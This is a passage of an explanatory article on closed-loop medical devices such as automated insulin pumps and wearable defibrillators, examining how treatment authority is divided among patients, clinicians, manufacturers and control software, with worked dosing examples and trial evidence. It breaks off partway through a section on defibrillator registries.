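# Shared control of a human body: who decides when a person, a clinician and an automated medical device disagree

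## What does it mean for a machine to share control of a body?

Some medical devices track a bodily variable, such as glucose or heart rhythm, and automatically adjust treatment to keep it where it should be, without waiting for anyone's approval. Engineers and regulators call these devices physiologic closed-loop controllers. People wear them or carry them as implants, and hospitals use them at the bedside. The patient, clinicians, the company that built the device and the device's software all help determine the treatment, and their choices can conflict.

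On an ordinary night, a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes too little insulin to survive on, sleeps with a glucose sensor under the skin and a pump that slowly delivers background ("basal") insulin. At 3 a.m. the sensor reads 110 mg/dL, and glucose is falling by 1.2 mg/dL a minute. The pump's software predicts that at this rate glucose will reach 74 in half an hour, so it stops the insulin. Some time later glucose starts to rise and the pump resumes delivery, with the person asleep throughout.

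The software behind such a decision can be very simple. One marketed pump, Tandem's t:slim X2 with the Basal-IQ function, fits a straight line to the glucose readings, according to *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia*, a study of glucose alarms in children. The pump suspends basal insulin if the line falls below 80 mg/dL within the next 30 minutes, or if a reading has already fallen below 70 mg/dL. The suspension lasts between five minutes and two hours.

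Stopping insulin overnight makes low glucose less common but high morning glucose more common. The review *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* describes a 42-night randomized trial of a related suspension algorithm in 45 adolescents and adults. Glucose fell below 60 mg/dL on 21% of nights with the algorithm and 33% of nights without it. Participants woke with glucose above 180 mg/dL after 27% of nights with the algorithm and 21% without it. In a parallel group aged 11 to 14, this happened after 42% and 32% of nights. The trials found no serious adverse events, and most people would probably accept this tradeoff. Still, somebody had to decide how many high mornings to accept for each low prevented, and that decision was built into the software before the person went to bed.

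### The control loop

The pump, the sensor and the sleeper form a loop with four parts. A sensor measures the body. Software called the controller uses the measurements to decide on a treatment. An actuator (here the pump) carries out the decision. The body responds, the sensor measures the response, and the cycle repeats, about every five minutes in current insulin systems.

The controller needs something to aim at. Its setpoint is the value or range at which it tries to hold the measured variable, and the gap between setpoint and measurement is the error:

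error = setpoint − measurement

If the setpoint is 110 mg/dL and the reading is 160, the error is −50, and a controller that can give insulin will give more. Targets in current insulin systems range from 87 to 180 mg/dL, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, and only some systems let anyone adjust them. The pump in the opening case can only withhold insulin to keep glucose above a minimum, so it cannot respond to a reading of 250.

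A disturbance is anything outside the controller's decisions that pushes the variable away from the setpoint. For glucose, disturbances are usually meals, exercise, illness and stress. For a spinal cord stimulator, which treats chronic pain with electrical pulses, even a cough is a disturbance, because it moves the cord relative to the electrodes and changes how many nerve fibres each pulse activates.

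Delay is the time between a change in the body and the sensor's record of it, or between a treatment and its effect. Insulin systems have both kinds. The sensor sits in the fluid between cells, where glucose lags behind blood glucose, and Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, put the onset of rapid-acting insulin at 10 to 15 minutes after delivery and its peak at one to two hours. A controller that ignored these delays would give insulin when glucose was high, give more ten minutes later because glucose was still high, and continue until the doses acted together and glucose crashed. Marks, Piper and colleagues, in *Challenges and Opportunities for Physiologically Controlled Therapy in Neural Systems*, list this kind of instability, in which attempts to limit deviations from a setpoint produce them, among the risks of closing a loop.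 The pump in the opening case acts on a forecast because no pump can remove insulin it has delivered, and by the time glucose is low, the insulin responsible has been under the skin for an hour or more.

Other closed-loop devices act on other organs, and how long people have to step in varies widely by device. The times below are rough because they depend on the patient and the fault.

| Device | What it measures | What it delivers | How fast harm follows an error | Who can intervene |
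|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin delivery | Glucose in the fluid under the skin | Insulin | Tens of minutes to hours | The user or a carer, if awake; a clinician between visits by changing settings |
| Pacemaker and implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) | The heart's electrical activity, usually through leads in the heart | Pacing pulses; from an ICD also a shock | Seconds to minutes after a missed rhythm; at once with a needless shock | A clinician with a programmer; a magnet over most ICDs suspends shocks |
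| Wearable defibrillator | The heart's electrical activity, through electrodes on the skin | A shock | Seconds to minutes | The wearer, while conscious, by pressing buttons that hold back the shock |
| Adaptive deep brain stimulation | Brain activity near the implanted electrodes | Electrical stimulation of changing strength | Seconds to hours, mostly as returning symptoms or side effects | A clinician, who sets limits; the patient, who may adjust within them or stop stimulation |
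| Heart pump | Pump speed and power, from which it estimates blood flow | Mechanical pumping of blood | Seconds to minutes if pumping fails | Clinicians, who set the speed; patient and carers, who manage power and alarms |
| Ventilator | Airway pressure and flow; in some modes also oxygen or carbon dioxide | Breaths, often with added oxygen | Minutes | Bedside staff, who can change the mode or ventilate by hand |

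The heart pump is a borderline case. Pumps in ordinary use mostly hold a speed that a clinician chose, so the pump regulates its own speed while the clinician judges what the body needs. Closed-loop versions exist in research. *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* (Khodaei, Candelino and colleagues, 2019) lists work on implanted rotary pumps that respond to pressure in the left ventricle or to the pulsing of the flow.

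### Four parties to one decision

Four parties have a hand in what such a device does:

- The person who wears or carries it. In most insulin systems the person announces meals, and in some also sets the limits. One Medtronic pump, the MiniMed 640G, decides when to suspend insulin by reference to a low limit that the user chooses, as *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* explains.
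- The clinician, who prescribes the device, chooses targets and limits, and reviews the results.
- The manufacturer, which decides what the software can do at all, which settings anyone may change, and which numbers stay fixed.
- The controller, which makes the individual decisions. It is a party only in the sense that its output takes effect. It has no interests in the matter and nobody can hold it to account.

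A clinician's goal for an automated device leaves some treatment decisions open. A target of 110 mg/dL doesn't determine how hard to push glucose towards it, or how much risk of low glucose to accept on the way, and controllers differ on both. In a randomized crossover study that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report, one type of controller kept glucose in range 74.4% of the time and another type 63.7%. The manufacturer largely makes the choice between them, and that choice affects the patient. Khodaei and colleagues come close to objecting that the list is too long because the controller only carries out what the clinician ordered. They argue that automated devices are not meant to replace clinical staff and that manual and automated treatment are broadly similar, since a clinician sets the goals in both and only the means of working the pump changes. They seem right about who sets the goals,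 but they don't address the decisions that remain.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

"Who is in control?" can be a question about authority, ability or responsibility. Authority is the power to make a treatment decision take effect. Ability is the skill and means to make that decision well, including being awake and having the necessary information. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the result. Designers of human–machine systems generally try to keep the three matched, so that nobody has authority over a task they can't perform or answers for a decision they had no power to change.

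With an older insulin pump, authority, ability and responsibility could fall to different parties. Medtronic's Paradigm Veo sounded an alarm when its sensor detected low glucose, and suspended insulin for up to two hours if the patient did not acknowledge the alarm. The design let the patient decide first and passed the decision to the controller only if the patient did not respond. But *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, a review, notes that patients may be unconscious during a low, and a low that lasts two to four hours may lead to seizures. An unconscious patient has the authority to decide but is unable to act. The controller is able to stop the pump and gains the authority to do so once the alarm goes unanswered, but it cannot bear responsibility. That may fall to both the clinician who set the basal rate and the company that wrote the rule, though neither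 is present when the pump acts.

The mismatch can run the other way. The RNS System, an implant made by NeuroPace that stimulates the brain when it detects signs of a seizure, lets patients suspend treatment by holding a magnet close to the implant, unless the clinician has disabled that option during programming. If the option is disabled, a patient may be awake and able to hold the magnet in place, but lacks the authority to stop the stimulation.

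Inagaki and Sheridan, two engineers who study how people work with automation, note that "human-centered" design usually includes a rule that a human always has the last word. They argue that whether this rule is correct depends on the context, because human capabilities are limited and authority is tied to responsibility. Their argument is especially strong for medical devices, because low glucose or a dangerous heart rhythm can make a person unconscious just when a decision is needed. This supports giving the controller authority during those minutes, but not over everything else, such as the target it aims for on an ordinary afternoon.

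### In the loop and on the loop

*Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on devices that stimulate nerves and the brain, gives a clear recent account of how the clinician's position has changed. It sorts these devices by what the humans do. With a human in the loop, a person makes each change. The clinician programs a fixed level of stimulation, the patient reports how things went, and the clinician adjusts the settings at the next visit. The patient may also have a small programmer with limited choices, such as on, off and intensity within a preset range. The weakness is that settings meant to last weeks or months depend on how the patient was on the day of the appointment.

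With a human on the loop, people set the limits and supervise while the device makes the changes. The clinician chooses the setpoint, the starting dose, the highest and lowest permitted stimulation and the basic control rules, and the device then adjusts the dose on its own. The patient is also on the loop and can switch between programs, fine-tune the strength or make an emergency stop, which Marks and colleagues call "important but restricted programming capabilities".

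Marks and colleagues write that moving from a manual to an automated loop may reduce how often the clinical team has to act, but it doesn't reduce the team's responsibility. Clinicians still have to set limits, configure the algorithm, watch for alerts, check the logs, see the patient regularly, and take over if the automatic mode stops. They also need to understand what the device will do when something goes wrong.

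The part about frequency is a prediction, and the tutorial offers no count of visits or hours saved. The part about responsibility is a view about what clinicians owe their patients, and it is hard to live up to. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, or about 26,000 between two appointments three months apart, and no clinician can review them one by one. A clinician can plausibly answer for the policy, which includes the target, the limits, and whether anyone looked at the logs. Whoever designed the software has to be at least partly responsible for how it behaves inside those limits. The tutorial also lists duties for designers, and it cites an international standard that requires the device's display to convey its current state, mode and intent in a way that matches the operator's understanding. But several of its authors worked for or held shares in device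 manufacturers, which have a stake in how much of the burden stays with the clinic.

Under a strict definition, a human on the loop is usually not sharing control. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) reserve the term for cases where human and machine act together, at the same time, on a task that either could perform alone under ideal conditions. A driver and a steering assistant both applying force to the same wheel would qualify. The definition excludes traded control, where human and machine take turns, as well as warning systems and full automation. The sleeper with the pump does not meet it because only the pump is active. The ICD does not meet it for the same reason, and also because patients cannot restart their own hearts.

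An older definition from Sheridan, which Abbink and colleagues also discuss, fits medical devices better: the human supervises some variables and directly controls others. This describes a person who doses for dinner and leaves the overnight insulin to the controller. "Shared control of a body" makes most sense in this looser way, as a division of authority over treatment among several parties who need not be active, or even awake, at the same time. The strict definition still comes with a useful design rule. Abbink and colleagues hold that when human and machine conflict, the machine should leave the human enough time and ability to influence what it does. An insulin system can often do this in the daytime, but an ICD has only seconds to respond to a lethal rhythm.

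### How much of this is artificial intelligence

So far, very little of this control involves AI. According to the review *Closed-loop therapy*, the controllers in approved insulin systems usually belong to three families of conventional control software. Some respond to the current and past gap between measured and target glucose, some forecast glucose with a mathematical model, and some apply graded if-then rules. Certain systems also adapt to their user over time, which need not involve machine learning. In neuromodulation, Marks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the devices then available had no embedded AI.

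Treatment is beginning to use learned components (software whose behaviour comes from training on data) in several ways. Marks and colleagues describe how AI outside the body analyses recordings pooled from many implants, and how researchers use the results to improve the simpler algorithm that each implant runs. For dosing advice, *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* describes a program that learned insulin doses for type 2 diabetes by trial and error on a model of the patient, and a randomized trial in which a conversational voice application managed adults' basal insulin. The review treats both as separate from closed-loop pumps.

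Evidence is more limited inside the loop itself. In September 2026, Al-Dhaleai and colleagues reported a pilot crossover trial comparing a neural-network controller with an established model-based one. Time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.5% with the model-based controller, time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% and 1.8%, and the network needed a sixth of the computation. A pilot can't show that the two are equally safe, particularly in rare situations. The results suggest, and the review agrees, that the near-term gain may be reduced computation more than better treatment.

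A larger change would come from controllers that no longer need the user to announce meals. In *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026) found 69 studies of algorithms built to detect unannounced meals and compensate for them, some using hand-written rules and some using machine learning. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues still describe current systems as predominantly hybrid, and give the slowness of sensors and of insulin under the skin as a main reason. If the newer algorithms overcome these delays, the controller will take over the dosing decision that most insulin users still make several times a day.

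## How is authority divided inside one control loop?

The most visible decision an insulin pump user makes is telling the pump about a meal. Most other decisions are harder to see because someone made them weeks or years earlier, either on a settings screen or in software without one. Changing the target alters every later delivery, including those at night, while pressing "stop" ends only one. Tracing where each number in a single five-minute cycle came from helps show who has authority over the treatment.

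### One five-minute cycle

The cycle starts with a glucose reading from the sensor. The controller combines it with earlier readings to forecast glucose. Systems differ widely in how far ahead they do this. A July 2026 comparison by ADCES, the US Association of Diabetes Care & Education Specialists, gives 30 minutes for Tandem's current software, 60 minutes for Insulet's Omnipod 5 and six hours for Sequel's twiist. According to twiist's *Loop Algorithm*, the controller builds its forecast as 72 successive predictions from the pump's settings, recent insulin, carbohydrate entries and sensor readings. A six-hour forecast can account for a slowly absorbed meal, but it depends more on whether the user described the meal correctly.

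The controller then works out how much insulin would bring glucose to the target. Some of that insulin may already be under the skin. Clinicians call insulin that has yet to act "insulin on board", and the controller subtracts it. In its simplest form the sum is:

correction dose = (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board

The correction factor is how much one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose. The subtraction keeps slow-acting doses from piling up.

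The result is only a proposal. Further rules reduce it if it exceeds a cap, or set it to zero if glucose is low. The pump delivers what remains, either by changing the basal rate or by giving a bolus, a dose delivered all at once. Omnipod 5 and the twiist correct high glucose automatically only by raising the basal rate. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, Tandem's pumps and Beta Bionics' iLet also give automatic correction boluses. The controller records the delivery and counts it as insulin on board in the next cycle.

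### An example with numbers

The following illustrative example is simpler than any marketed controller. It leaves out the forecast and treats background insulin separately.

- (220 − 110) ÷ 50 = 2.2 units to bring glucose from 220 to 110 mg/dL
- 2.2 − 1.2 = 1.0 unit after subtracting the insulin on board
- 3 units an hour ÷ 12 cycles = 0.25 units allowed per cycle
- 1.0 ÷ 0.25 = 4 cycles to deliver the correction

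| Number | Value | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 220 mg/dL | Nobody; the sensor measured it |
| Target | 110 mg/dL | The user or clinician, from the options the manufacturer offers |
| Correction factor | 50 mg/dL per unit | Usually the clinician, on pumps that accept one |
| Insulin on board | 1.2 units | The software calculated it from past doses and an assumed duration of action, which the manufacturer or the clinician chose |
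| Cap | 3 units an hour | The clinician on some pumps, the manufacturer on others |
| Length of cycle | 5 minutes | The manufacturer |

Changing any of these numbers changes the treatment. If the person raises the target to 150 for an afternoon of sport, the correction falls from 1.0 unit to 0.2. If the clinician lowers the correction factor to 40, the correction rises to 1.55 units and takes seven cycles.

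The insulin on board also depends on a choice about how long the software assumes insulin keeps working. Suppose the 1.2 units are what remains of 1.6 units delivered an hour ago, and the software assumes that insulin wears off evenly over four hours. If someone shortens that duration to two hours, the software counts only 0.8 units as active and the correction rises to 1.4 units, although the amount of insulin under the skin hasn't changed. The MiniMed 780G has this setting, and ADCES describes two hours as the choice for the most aggressive delivery. Rapid-acting insulin may only just have peaked by then, so two hours can't be literally when it stops working. Although the setting is named for how long insulin acts, it really controls how aggressively the device delivers insulin. According to *Pump Up your Knowledge* (Gambrell, 2026), a set of teaching slides for pharmacists, Tandem fixes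 the duration at five hours, and the twiist fixes it at six.

The cap can reduce the total dose as well as slow it down, because the controller recalculates the correction every cycle. Suppose glucose falls to 200 after the first 0.25 units and stays there. The second calculation gives 0.35 units, of which the cap allows 0.25, and the third gives 0.10. The person receives a total of 0.60 units instead of 1.0. The smaller dose is good if the reading of 220 was a sensor error, but worse if a slow meal is about to push glucose back up. If the cap of 3 units an hour also had to cover background insulin of 1 unit an hour, the original correction would take six cycles.

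### How controllers calculate the proposed dose

Commercial controllers use more complex calculations than this one, and the important choices are in different parts of the calculation for each of the three families of control software from the previous section.

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control responds to the gap between glucose and target. With G for glucose and T for the target, the basic formula is:

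insulin rate = Kp(G − T) + Ki ∫(G − T) dt + Kd dG/dt

G − T is the error from the previous section with its sign reversed, since insulin lowers glucose. The first term responds to how high glucose is now, the second to how far and how long it has been away from the target, and the third to how fast it is changing. The constants Kp, Ki and Kd, called gains, determine how strongly the controller reacts to each. A large Ki corrects a persistent high, but it can keep insulin flowing after glucose has come down, because the accumulated total takes time to shrink. For this reason, designers of insulin systems often subtract an estimate of active insulin.

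Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of how this person's glucose responds to insulin. At each cycle the controller searches for the series of future doses u that makes the following total as small as possible, while keeping every dose between zero and a maximum:

Σ (predicted glucose − target)² + λ Σ (change in dose)²

The controller delivers only the first dose in the series, discards the rest and repeats the search five minutes later with a new reading. The weight λ penalizes abrupt changes in dosing. Many versions also penalize a predicted low more heavily than an equally large high, so the penalties set the tradeoff between lows and highs. In the crossover study that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report, a controller of this type kept glucose in range for longer than a PID controller did.

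Fuzzy logic replaces the formula with rules that can apply in part. In another made-up example, a glucose of 170 counts as 60% "high" and 40% "in range". If the rule for "high" adds 0.5 units and the rule for "in range" adds nothing, the controller gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 units. Designers can base such rules on what experienced clinicians do, which makes the rules fairly easy to read. But a few clinicians' habits may then shape the treatment of thousands of people.

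The manufacturer normally chooses these gains, penalties and rules, and with them settles what the clinician's target leaves open.

### Who sets what on current systems

The table below compares five systems sold in the United States, using the 2026 documents from ADCES and Gambrell. The iLet's dose limit comes from Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Guide* (2025). "Programmed" means the user or clinician enters the number.

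| System | Target (mg/dL) | Basal rates | Correction factor | Limit on automatic delivery | Meal dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | 100, 110 or 120, one for the whole day | Software, from total daily insulin | Not adjustable in automated mode | Manufacturer sets the maximum automatic basal; correction boluses at most every five minutes | User enters grams of carbohydrate |
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | Fixed range of 112.5–160, with alternative ranges for sleep and exercise | Programmed, then adjusted by software | Programmed; affects automatic delivery | Manufacturer allows one correction bolus an hour | User enters grams |
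| Omnipod 5 | 100 (US only) to 150 in steps of 10; can vary through the day | Software, from total daily insulin | Programmed; affects boluses | Manufacturer allows up to four times the software's own basal rate | User enters grams |
| twiist | Any range between 87 and 180; the controller aims for the middle | Programmed, then adjusted by software | Programmed; affects boluses | Programmed maximum basal rate | User enters grams and can add how fast the food absorbs |
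| iLet | 110, 120 or 130; up to two a day | Software, first from body weight, then from experience | None | Manufacturer allows 3 units per five-minute step | User announces a usual, larger or smaller meal; software sizes the dose |

On the four systems that take carbohydrate entries in grams, the pump converts the grams to insulin using a carbohydrate ratio, the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers. Someone also has to choose that ratio.

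The same setting can have different authority on different pumps. On a Tandem pump, a clinician who raises the programmed basal rate changes what the controller delivers, because the controller starts from that rate. On an Omnipod 5 in automated mode, the same change does not affect automatic insulin delivery, because the software works from its own estimate. A clinician who moves between systems could therefore adjust a setting, see no improvement, and draw the wrong conclusion about the patient.

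A preset schedule can also determine what the controller is allowed to do. Tandem's sleep setting narrows the target range to 112.5–120 and turns off automatic correction boluses. One of Gambrell's test cases is a man with high glucose who has been staying up late to watch sport, and the sleep schedule is among the settings the pharmacist has to consider. If the schedule says he is asleep while he is still up and eating, the controller will withhold correction boluses it could otherwise have given.

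Someone also decides which glucose targets a pump offers. An Omnipod 5 user can choose a target of 100 mg/dL in the United States, but no lower than 110 elsewhere. On Tandem's pumps, nobody outside the company can change the ordinary range. The wearer can only switch to a range for sleep or exercise.

Authority is less clearly divided between user and clinician than the table suggests, because both can usually reach the same screen. The iLet's user guide warns people not to change their settings without guidance from their healthcare provider, but the passcode that can lock the device is optional, and the user sets it. The clinician's authority over the target therefore depends largely on the user's cooperation, or on a parent's if the user is a child.

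### A pump with almost no settings and a pump with many

The iLet and the twiist are at opposite ends of this range. The iLet needs only the user's body weight to start. According to Beta Bionics' guide for clinicians, *iLet Bionic Pancreas System* (2024), it accepts no basal rates, correction factor or carbohydrate ratio, and the only treatment setting anyone can change is the glucose target. The options are "Lower" (110 mg/dL), "Usual" (120 mg/dL) and "Higher" (130 mg/dL).

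The guide treats these numbers as irrelevant to users and leaves them out of routine training because average glucose almost always ends up above the target, and moving from one target to the next changes the average by about 7 mg/dL instead of 10. Still, a person who selects "Lower" may be making the only formal choice the device offers without knowing what they chose.

The iLet calculates insulin doses with three algorithms. One keeps a baseline basal dose for each of the day's 288 five-minute steps and adjusts it to current glucose and its trend. Another uses model predictive control to add correction boluses. The third sizes meal doses. The company's user guide describes conventional control software that updates its own parameters from recent doses and readings, though it calls this adaptation "autonomous lifelong learning".

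The user's behaviour at meals can take the place of settings. The software keeps separate estimates for breakfast, lunch and dinner, each based on the bolus insulin the person needed in the four hours after earlier announcements of that meal. It aims to supply 75% of that amount at the start. If recent dinners took 8 units, the software gives 6 units for a "Usual" dinner, 3 for "Less" and 9 for "More", and the correction algorithm adds whatever else is needed. ADCES advises new users to space meals at least four hours apart in the first week and to eat mostly usual-sized ones, so that the doses adapt well.

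The software doesn't learn from a meal if glucose was above 200 mg/dL when the meal was announced or four hours later (with the "Usual" target), because a blocked or dislodged tube could explain the high reading and the insulin may never have reached the body. This rule could also slow the learning for someone whose meal dose is too small and who is still above 200 four hours later, although the other two algorithms would continue to respond.

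The manufacturer also sets every dose limit. Basal insulin can't exceed 0.045 units per kilogram per hour, or 2.7 units an hour for a 60 kg person. Basal and correction insulin together can't exceed 3 units in a five-minute step when the sensor is working, and a meal dose can't exceed 24 units. Beta Bionics says no other hard limit applies over a longer period. The iLet's cap would allow the 1.0-unit correction in the example above in a single step, so protection against repeated doses depends mainly on how well the software estimates insulin on board. That estimate is based on insulin in the blood peaking 65 minutes after delivery. This is an average for people with type 1 diabetes, and nobody can adjust it for a person who absorbs insulin more slowly.

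The iLet sets the size of each insulin dose, but the user triggers the meal dose by announcing a meal. The software then issues that dose whatever the current glucose or target. Even when glucose falls to 60 mg/dL or below and the iLet stops all other insulin, a meal announcement can still produce a dose. This makes the announcement a powerful command for a device with so few settings. When Senseonics and Beta Bionics (2026) announced the launch of the iLet with a year-long glucose sensor, they said that it "makes 100% of insulin dosing decisions". This is true of dose size, but the same press release notes that users must be "carb aware".

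The twiist leaves far more decisions to users and clinicians than the iLet does. According to ADCES's *twiist by sequel*, they can program a different basal rate for every half hour, at up to 30 units an hour. The iLet's highest possible basal rate, at the maximum body weight it accepts, is 11.5 units an hour. Twiist users also choose the correction range, correction factor, carbohydrate ratio and maximum basal rate, which ADCES recommends setting at five times the highest programmed rate. They can describe a meal as fast, medium or slow by tapping a lollipop, taco or pizza icon, or enter an absorption time between 30 minutes and eight hours. There are separate presets for exercise and for the hour before a meal.

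The twiist's software adjusts basal insulin on its own, but it can only recommend a correction bolus and needs the user's confirmation to deliver it, according to twiist's *Safety Information*. The user is therefore on the loop for basal insulin and in the loop for boluses, sometimes within the same five minutes. The software comes from Tidepool Loop, a project that people with diabetes built themselves, which may help explain why it exposes so many settings. The manufacturer still controls some values, including the six-hour duration of insulin action.

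Clinical slides from T1D Exchange (2026) show the additional authority in use. A patient planning a pregnancy moved from an Omnipod 5 to the twiist in January 2026, with a correction range of 87 to 110 mg/dL. The midpoint, 98.5, is slightly below the lowest target on her old pump. By week 22 of the pregnancy, people had raised her programmed basal insulin from 19.4 to 22.6 units a day and her maximum basal rate from 5 to 6 units an hour. Within that limit, the controller delivered 25.8 units of basal insulin a day, about 14% more than programmed. Two weeks after the switch, her glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL 76% of the time, compared with 77% on the Omnipod, and below that range 1% of the time, compared with 3%. One patient's results can't show which pump is better, and the slides present hers as a case of sudden ketones (acids that build up when the body lacks insulin) and high glucose.

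The iLet is now moving a little in the other direction. In September 2026, Beta Bionics (2026) announced a new version of its dosing algorithm with three modes: "Original", "Optimized", which incorporates lessons from existing users, and "Conservative", which corrects high glucose more gently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in December (RTTNews, *Beta Bionics' 3D Intelligence Algorithm Wins FDA Clearance*, 2026). The company presents this as more choice for people with diabetes, but by its own description the clinician chooses the mode, so the person wearing the pump may get a more suitable controller but gains no new authority over it.

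### Do people do worse with fewer choices?

The best evidence on the iLet is the main trial behind its FDA clearance, published by the Bionic Pancreas Research Group in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 326 people aged 6 to 79 with type 1 diabetes to the iLet or standard care, in a two-to-one ratio, for 13 weeks. Standard care meant a glucose sensor plus the person's existing method of insulin delivery, which for some was another automated system.

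HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with standard care. Time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, reached 65% with the iLet, 11 percentage points (about 2.6 hours a day) more than with standard care. Time below 54 mg/dL was about the same in both groups. Severe low glucose, a low that requires another person's help, occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 times with standard care.

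That last difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.39), and the rates correspond to only about ten events against three. The trial was too small and short to show that severe lows are equally common with the iLet, so the lack of significance is not reassuring. The HbA1c result is much firmer. It shows that many people can hand over control of basal rates, correction factors and carbohydrate ratios and end up with better average glucose than they had before. This is strong evidence against the view that good treatment needs a patient or clinician to tune those numbers.

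Data from ordinary use point the same way but are weaker. Among 14,952 iLet users, average HbA1c was 8.9% before they started and an estimated 7.3% afterwards, according to secwatch.observer's *FDA clears Beta Bionics Mint patch pump; 3D Intelligence 510(k) submitted* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing. More than 84% met the American Diabetes Association's goals for limiting low glucose. However, the first HbA1c figure comes from blood tests and the second from sensor readings. There was also no comparison group, and people who start a new device when their glucose is unusually high tend to improve somewhat anyway.

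Both groups of iLet users ended with an HbA1c of about 7.3%, although one began a percentage point higher. One explanation is that the controller largely determines its users' final HbA1c. If so, people who start with a higher HbA1c gain the most from handing over their settings. Someone who already kept theirs at 6.5% through careful dosing might see no improvement or do worse, and the strictest target they could choose on the iLet is "Lower".

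Results from pumps with more settings don't show whether adjustable pumps work better. MiniMed (2026), the company that now sells the MiniMed pumps, reports up to 80% time in range among real-world users of its SmartGuard software who kept to the recommended settings. That figure isn't directly comparable with the iLet trial's 65%, because "up to" describes the better results and the users were different people with different starting points. The condition about recommended settings could also support having fewer settings. If the best results require particular settings, some users get worse results because they are free to choose others, and the manufacturer could have fixed those settings itself.

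None of these comparisons isolates the effect of removing choices. The iLet differs from other systems in its algorithm, its targets and how it handles meals, and the pivotal trial compared the whole system with a mixture of other treatments. The iLet may have done well because it takes choices away, or because its controller is good enough to make up for their absence.

A cleaner test would keep the pump, the sensor and the controller the same and vary only what the user may decide. An early study of a MiniMed algorithm called Vivera comes closer to this. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that 24 adults used it for three consecutive three-week phases, beginning with full meal announcements. The results suggest that it may keep glucose on target even without the announcements. The study was too small and its phases too short to show much about severe lows, and most users would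 probably be glad to give up the daily task it removed, announcing meals. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent trial for settings, in which one group could change the target, the correction factor and the cap while another used the same controller with all three locked.

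## Which decisions can the person or the clinician overrule?

Settings chosen weeks earlier can't cover every situation, so many automated devices also let someone overrule the controller at the moment of treatment. That person may be able to veto a treatment the controller was about to give, which stops it without replacing it, or override the controller's decision by substituting another. The table gives one device for each method, and one whose wearer can't do either. The insulin examples come from the July 2026 comparison by ADCES.

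| What the person can do | Device | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Veto a treatment before it starts | LifeVest wearable defibrillator | The wearer holds two buttons, and no shock follows |
| Replace a dose | Tandem's insulin pumps | The user changes the bolus that the pump suggests |
| Change the target for a while | MiniMed 780G | The target rises to 150 mg/dL for between 30 minutes and 24 hours, and automatic correction boluses stop |
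| Suspend treatment | iLet | The user pauses insulin for a chosen time |
| Nothing | ICD | The shock comes without a warning to which the wearer could respond |

A pump can allow some of these actions and forbid others. MiniMed 780G users can raise the target for an afternoon, but they can't change the bolus the pump suggests. iLet users can pause insulin but can't give themselves a dose they choose. There is a medical reason to make it easier to ask for less insulin than for more, because a short pause usually does little harm and an excess dose can't be taken back. But this restriction leaves users with few options when they think the controller is giving too little.

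### A shock the wearer can stop

Doctors prescribe wearable defibrillators for a few weeks or months to people whose risk of a lethal heart rhythm may be temporary, for example after a heart attack. The device looks for two rhythms. In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that some people can tolerate for a time. ZOLL's LifeVest, the model in most of the published studies, responds to them in four steps:

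1. Electrodes against the skin pick up the heartbeat, and software checks its rate and shape. According to Kovacs, Burri and colleagues (2021), in *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, the device needs five to six seconds to recognize a dangerous rhythm and another ten to confirm it.
2. The alarm starts. A brochure for physicians from ZOLL lists a vibration, a siren that gets louder, and a voice that warns of a possible shock.
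3. A conscious wearer presses and holds two buttons. The alarms stop and the device withholds the shock. If the wearer lets go, the sequence resumes, according to a summary from the FDA.
4. If nobody holds the buttons, the device releases a gel that helps conduct the current, warns bystanders not to touch the patient, and delivers a shock. It can give up to five.

The physician sets the heart rates that trigger this sequence. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (Dang, Lacour and colleagues, 2024) reports that most patients at a Berlin hospital had a threshold of 150 to 160 beats a minute for tachycardia and 200 to 210 for fibrillation. The response time was usually 60 seconds for tachycardia and always 25 seconds for fibrillation. People in tachycardia are more likely to be awake and able to veto the shock, and the longer response time gives them more chance to do so.

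The buttons test whether the wearer is conscious. Ventricular fibrillation makes a person pass out within seconds, so someone who can still hold two buttons probably doesn't need a shock at that moment. The wearer loses the veto when they can no longer use it, which ties authority to ability more closely than most medical devices do. The test fails if somebody else presses the buttons, so a frightened relative could block a shock that the patient needs. ZOLL's *LifeVest Wearable Defibrillator Emergency Patient Management* tells emergency staff that only the patient should hold the buttons, which suggests that the device can't detect who is pressing them.

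### How often wearers use the veto

*Wearable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction* (Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of VEST, the main randomized trial of the LifeVest. The trial enrolled people who had just had a heart attack and whose hearts pumped weakly, and assigned 1,524 of them to a LifeVest plus standard treatment and 778 to standard treatment alone. Over 90 days, 20 people in the LifeVest group received an appropriate shock, meaning one for a dangerous ventricular rhythm, and nine received an inappropriate one. Sixty-nine people stopped a shock by pressing the buttons, more than twice as many as received one.

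Registries have since followed wearers in ordinary care. *Sudden cardiac death in newly diagnosed non-ischaemic or ischaemic cardiomyopathy* (Duncker, Marijon and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,598 people in Germany and was funded by ZOLL. *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* covers 781 people in a European registry.

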